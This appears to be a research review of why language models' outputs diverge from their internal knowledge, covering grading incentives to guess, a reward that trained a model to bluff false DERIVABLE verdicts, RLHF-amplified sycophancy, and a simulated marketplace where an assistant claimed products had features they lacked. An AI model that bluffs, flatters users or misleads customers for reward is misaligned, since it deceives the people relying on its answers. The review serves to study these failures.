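Under binary grading, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so abstaining is never the best choice. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. With *t* = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.9.

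Benchmarks are not training rewards, so the argument also depends on developers training models towards the same kind of score. Where researchers have done this, the result is as expected. *KARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with binary rewards raised accuracy but eliminated abstention. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 points for "I don't know" led Qwen-3-4B to abstain on 41.0% of medical multiple-choice questions. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but it also gave fewer correct ones. The same reward made a 2-billion-parameter Granite model abstain on every question. On open-ended questions the method failed, because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

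Granite's response suggests that a model can learn a blanket policy instead of using its confidence in each answer. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found something similar with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which solved about 70% of a set of school maths problems. They trained it with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction for a mistake. With a deduction of about 9 points, both runs ended with the model declining at least 97% of problems. It could presumably solve more than 3% of them reliably enough that answering would earn more on average than declining, so the policy it learned seems to reflect its average accuracy rather than its chance of solving each problem.

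Binary grading could explain why models give confident answers even when probes detect a likely error. The best guess is still the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, so guessing leaves out the model's uncertainty without contradicting its estimate. But binary grading can't explain why a model gives a wrong answer when it has the right one available, since the right one would have earned the point.

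### A reward for a false verdict

Bottman and Oblomkov also designed a reward that does favour a false answer. They gave a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B a set of facts and some rules for deriving new ones, then asked it whether a given goal could be derived. They made each problem with an underivable goal by changing one item in one rule of a problem with a derivable goal, so the two had the same facts and number of rules.

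The answer DERIVABLE without a valid proof earned a reward *b*, whether or not it was true. UNDERIVABLE earned *r*, but only with a correct list of everything that could be derived. The model initially got this list right with probability *p* = 0.77. On an underivable problem, the honest answer, UNDERIVABLE, therefore earned *pr* on average, while bluffing with DERIVABLE always earned *b*. Honesty earned the higher average reward only if *pr*/*b* was above 1.

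No run above the threshold of 1 ended in collapse, defined as honest answers on at most 20% of underivable problems. At 0.80, the runs from both training seeds collapsed. At 0.95, all four runs became less honest and then recovered, because training also improved the model's lists until honest answers earned more reward than dishonest ones. Control runs rewarded honest answers at random, at the same average rate but regardless of whether the list was correct. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with checked lists avoided collapse, and none of the runs with random rewards did.

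Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to separate derivable from underivable problems. When they applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models, its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99. But at its original threshold, the probe classified 55 to 98% of underivable problems as derivable, as the models now did in their answers. In runs that ended honest, the probe remained at least 91% accurate.

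This is the most direct evidence that a reward can create a gap between what a model encodes and what it outputs, because the same model answered honestly before training and bluffed afterwards. It also shows how the incentive and threshold explanations can both be true. Training moved the underivable problems past the probe's threshold, but they remained distinct from the derivable ones. Before training, an update on one problem moved the verdict on the others by nearly the same amount whether or not they were derivable, as if the update shifted a single shared bias.

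A related experiment with two code models had a similar side effect. The researchers set a high reward for finding bugs, with *pr*/*b* at 3, which made the models more willing to report bugs everywhere. The share of correct programs that they recognised as correct fell from 80% to 45% in one model and from 74% to 52% in the other.

The probe may be detecting the answer the model was inclined to give rather than whether the problem is derivable. The original model answered about 99% of underivable problems honestly, so the probe's labels nearly coincided with the answers the model was about to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the general point that a probe fitted only where a model answers truthfully can't distinguish the truth from the answer that the task calls for. A collapsed model gives nearly the same answer to every problem, so the answer alone can't produce an AUROC of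 0.92. But a weaker leftover tendency to say UNDERIVABLE could, and it might also be visible in the logits. Measuring the AUROC of the logit margin in the collapsed models would show whether the logits still separate derivable from underivable problems even though the final answers don't.

### How human feedback can reward agreement

No one designs a reward for flattery, but human feedback can create one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce replies with high predicted rewards while staying close to its starting behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training:

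π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_base(*y* | *x*) · e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*))

Training multiplies the original probability of each reply by a factor that grows with the reply's reward. The parameter β sets the strength of training. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model gets a reward of 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 40% of the time afterward, but one that agreed 1% of the time would agree only 2.7% of the time.

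Light training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs if agreeing replies receive a higher average reward than corrections. Under stronger training, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can increase agreement even when the average favors corrections. Shapira and colleagues trace the reward for agreement to the raters, who may find agreement more supportive or share the user's mistake.

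To see how often the condition holds, the study generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts containing a false belief, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies. On the rest, which were the majority, the same procedure made agreement less common, so the reward models didn't reward flattery in general. The theory predicts which replies become more common without referring to activations, so its predictions are the same whether or not the model represents the user's belief as false.

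### Where a user's opinion takes over

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for where inside models a user's opinion changes the answer. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference.

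Wang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They rescaled the logits of the four options so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1:

DS(*x*) = (*l*_x − *l*_min) / (*l*_max − *l*_min)

In the first ten layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. At around layers 16 to 19, the correct answer moved ahead when the prompt left out the opinion, and the user's answer moved ahead when the prompt included it.

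When the prompt contained an opinion, the correct answer didn't have a strong lead at any layer. This doesn't fit the word "overridden", which suggests that the model first settled on the truth and then abandoned it. The model may still have worked out the correct answer in a form that the logit lens can't read, and a probe for the correct option could test this.

The researchers also patched activations between the two conditions. When they inserted an activation from a run without the opinion into a run with it, Llama's agreement fell by 36%, and the reverse patch raised agreement to 47%. But they patched layer 32, the model's last, so the patch largely copies over the other run's answer, as in Ding and Zhang's experiment. The result doesn't show that the change at layers 16 to 19 causes the agreement.

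OPT 6.7B and Pythia 6.9B, which are base models without RLHF, also agreed with the user. A model trained only to continue text may repeat a stated answer because texts often do. Agreement therefore doesn't require RLHF, though RLHF can amplify it.

### Selling products that lack a feature

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared models before and after RLHF in a simulated marketplace. They use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth. In each of 1,200 scenarios, an assistant helped a customer who wanted a feature such as 5G support. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or gave it no information either way. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B then claimed that the product had the feature.

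| What the assistant was told | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training had aimed at immediate user satisfaction, and it succeeded, with over 80% of replies getting the top rating afterwards.

To check whether the model had become confused about the products, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about them and took the probability of the first token of its answer as its belief *p*. They compared this with its claim *y* to the customer, which is 1 if the model said the product had the feature and 0 if it said the product lacked it. The Bullshit Index is

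BI = 1 − |*r*_pb(*p*, *y*)|

where *r*_pb is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is near 0 if claims follow beliefs closely and near 1 if they are unrelated. It is also near 0 for a model that systematically says the opposite of what it believes, since a consistent liar isn't indifferent to the truth. After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model didn't lose track of the truth as much as it stopped being committed to reporting it.

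The experiment measures the model's belief from its answer probabilities rather than its activations, so it does not quite show a gap between encoding and output. It compares two outputs, the model's answer to a direct question and its reply to a customer. It shows that the model could still give the information when asked, as in the triage study by Yamin and colleagues.

The index can also rise because a model has lowered its threshold for making a claim, without becoming indifferent. Suppose a model assigns ten products probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 of having a feature. If it claims the feature for the top five, the index is 0.13. If it claims the feature for all but the lowest, the index is 0.48. Every claim still depends on the model's belief, yet the increase is larger than the one Liang and colleagues found.

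The figures in the table suggest that training both lowered the model's threshold for claiming a feature and made it worse at distinguishing products with the feature from those without it. If the model's tendency to claim a feature is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of product, a change of threshold that raised true claims from 87.5% to 97.8% would have raised false claims from 11.8% to about 37%, but they rose to 67.9%.

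RLHF also made paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, more common and more harmful to customers' decisions. A fund's assistant might mention strong past returns and leave out the high risk. A probe for false statements would not flag such a reply.

### What post-training leaves in place

If post-training changes what a model expresses and not what it represents, a truth probe fitted to the base model should still work on the assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, computing a truth direction from the average activations for true and false statements. On six sets of statements, a probe from the Llama base model classified the assistant's activations with 81 to 99% accuracy, never more than 2.3 percentage points worse than a probe from the assistant. Steering the assistant with the base model's direction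 also changed its TRUE and FALSE answers about as well as steering with the assistant's own.

Post-training also barely changed where the models stored facts. Du and colleagues patched activations from true statements into false ones at every layer and token, and the positions that affected the answer were almost the same before and after post-training. Patching activations from the base model into the post-trained model usually worked, but the reverse often failed, so post-training did add new representations of facts.

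The refusal direction changed much more. Removing the assistant's refusal direction reduced the assistant's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Adding the assistant's direction made the assistant refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* that information a model refuses to give can remain decodable after instruction tuning.

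These results fit the idea that post-training changes what a model says but leaves its knowledge mostly intact. However, they don't show a case where the model's answer contradicts the truth direction. The statements were simple, and nothing in the task encouraged the model to mislabel them. The probes also read activations at the token just before the model writes TRUE or FALSE, so the direction may partly represent the answer the model is about to give.

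A probe can also keep working after training because the training changed the model very little. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning alone whose activations were nearly identical to those of their base models, so it draws no conclusion from them. The result of Du and colleagues is more informative because the refusal direction changed, so training had clearly altered their assistants in some respects.

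Cases where the behaviour changes a lot are better evidence. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same base weights but different post-training. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that the newer model agreed with users' false claims about a tenth as often. The overlap between the attention heads involved in this agreement and those involved in lying hardly changed, and removing the associated direction had a larger effect in the newer model (27 percentage points) than in the older one (10.5). Post-training can therefore greatly reduce this kind of agreement without removing the internal signal connected with it.

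Post-training can also make a model's confidence less accurate. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, in which the base model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning. The uncertainty that outputs express can change in this way even when the model still favours the same answer.

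### Gaps that don't need post-training

Some gaps appear in models that never had post-training, so raters' preferences can't have caused them. Liu, Casper and colleagues found that the answers of one such model, GPT-J, on factual claims were far less accurate than a probe's. Badly placed thresholds also occur in base models, and in the models that Du and Hu checked, the recognition and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular before instruction tuning.

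Another possible cause is poor recall of facts, which Calderon and colleagues reported in GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Ye, Kim and colleagues investigated this in *LUMOS* (2026) using OLMo 2, whose training text is public. They wrote multiple-choice questions about entities that were very common in a sample of that text and entities that appeared only once, then tested the instruction-tuned models on them.

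| Model size | Accuracy, common entities | Accuracy, rare entities | Probe score, rare entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 86.5% | 53.6% | 84.3% |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% | 82.2% |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% | 84.3% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the models encode rare facts but often fail to retrieve them, and that this problem shrinks as models get larger. They warn that the absolute values of their metrics are not directly comparable, so the difference between 84% and 54% doesn't measure the gap. They say their probe measures how well correctness can be separated in the hidden states. If this means the correctness of the model's own answers, the probe may be another error probe that detects which questions are hard for the model. Ye and colleagues rank the metrics instead of comparing their absolute values, but this doesn't solve the problem with the probe.

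Comparisons within one metric are safer. Accuracy on rare entities rose by almost 15 points from the smallest model to the largest, while the probe's score hardly changed. Adding five worked examples to the prompt also raised the smallest model's accuracy on rare entities from 53.6% to 63.3%, although the examples weren't meant to supply the missing facts. Both results are consistent with a retrieval problem. An incentive to guess or to please applies to common and rare entities alike, so it doesn't explain why rarity matters so much. But Ye and colleagues didn't run the factual tests on the base models, so we can't tell from their results how much post-training contributed.

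### Which gaps incentives explain

Incentives are a good explanation when a reply that departs from the model's estimate gets a higher reward than one that follows it. This was true by design for the unproved verdicts, and the marketplace results closely fit this explanation. It is also true of agreement with users on prompts where the reward model scores agreement higher, although some of that behaviour comes from imitation. Binary grading explains why models don't express doubt. It may also encourage them to answer impossible requests as if they were ordinary ones, if nearly all the problems in training have a solution.

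Training doesn't, however, reward a model for miscounting apples, since a wrong count earns no points and raters have no reason to prefer it. The same applies to most of the wrong answers in *Inside-Out* and to the grid agent's attempts to walk into walls. In these cases, training may have failed to teach the model to use the information it encodes. More training on correct answers should help, as it did when Garcia trained Qwen3-8B to count.

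Qwen3-0.6B's 1,200 YES answers are harder to classify. Training that rewarded accuracy on such questions would have moved the threshold, so the model probably had little of it. But post-training could have given the model a general preference for agreement that pushed its margins towards YES. Measuring the same margins in its base model would show whether the offset was there before post-training.
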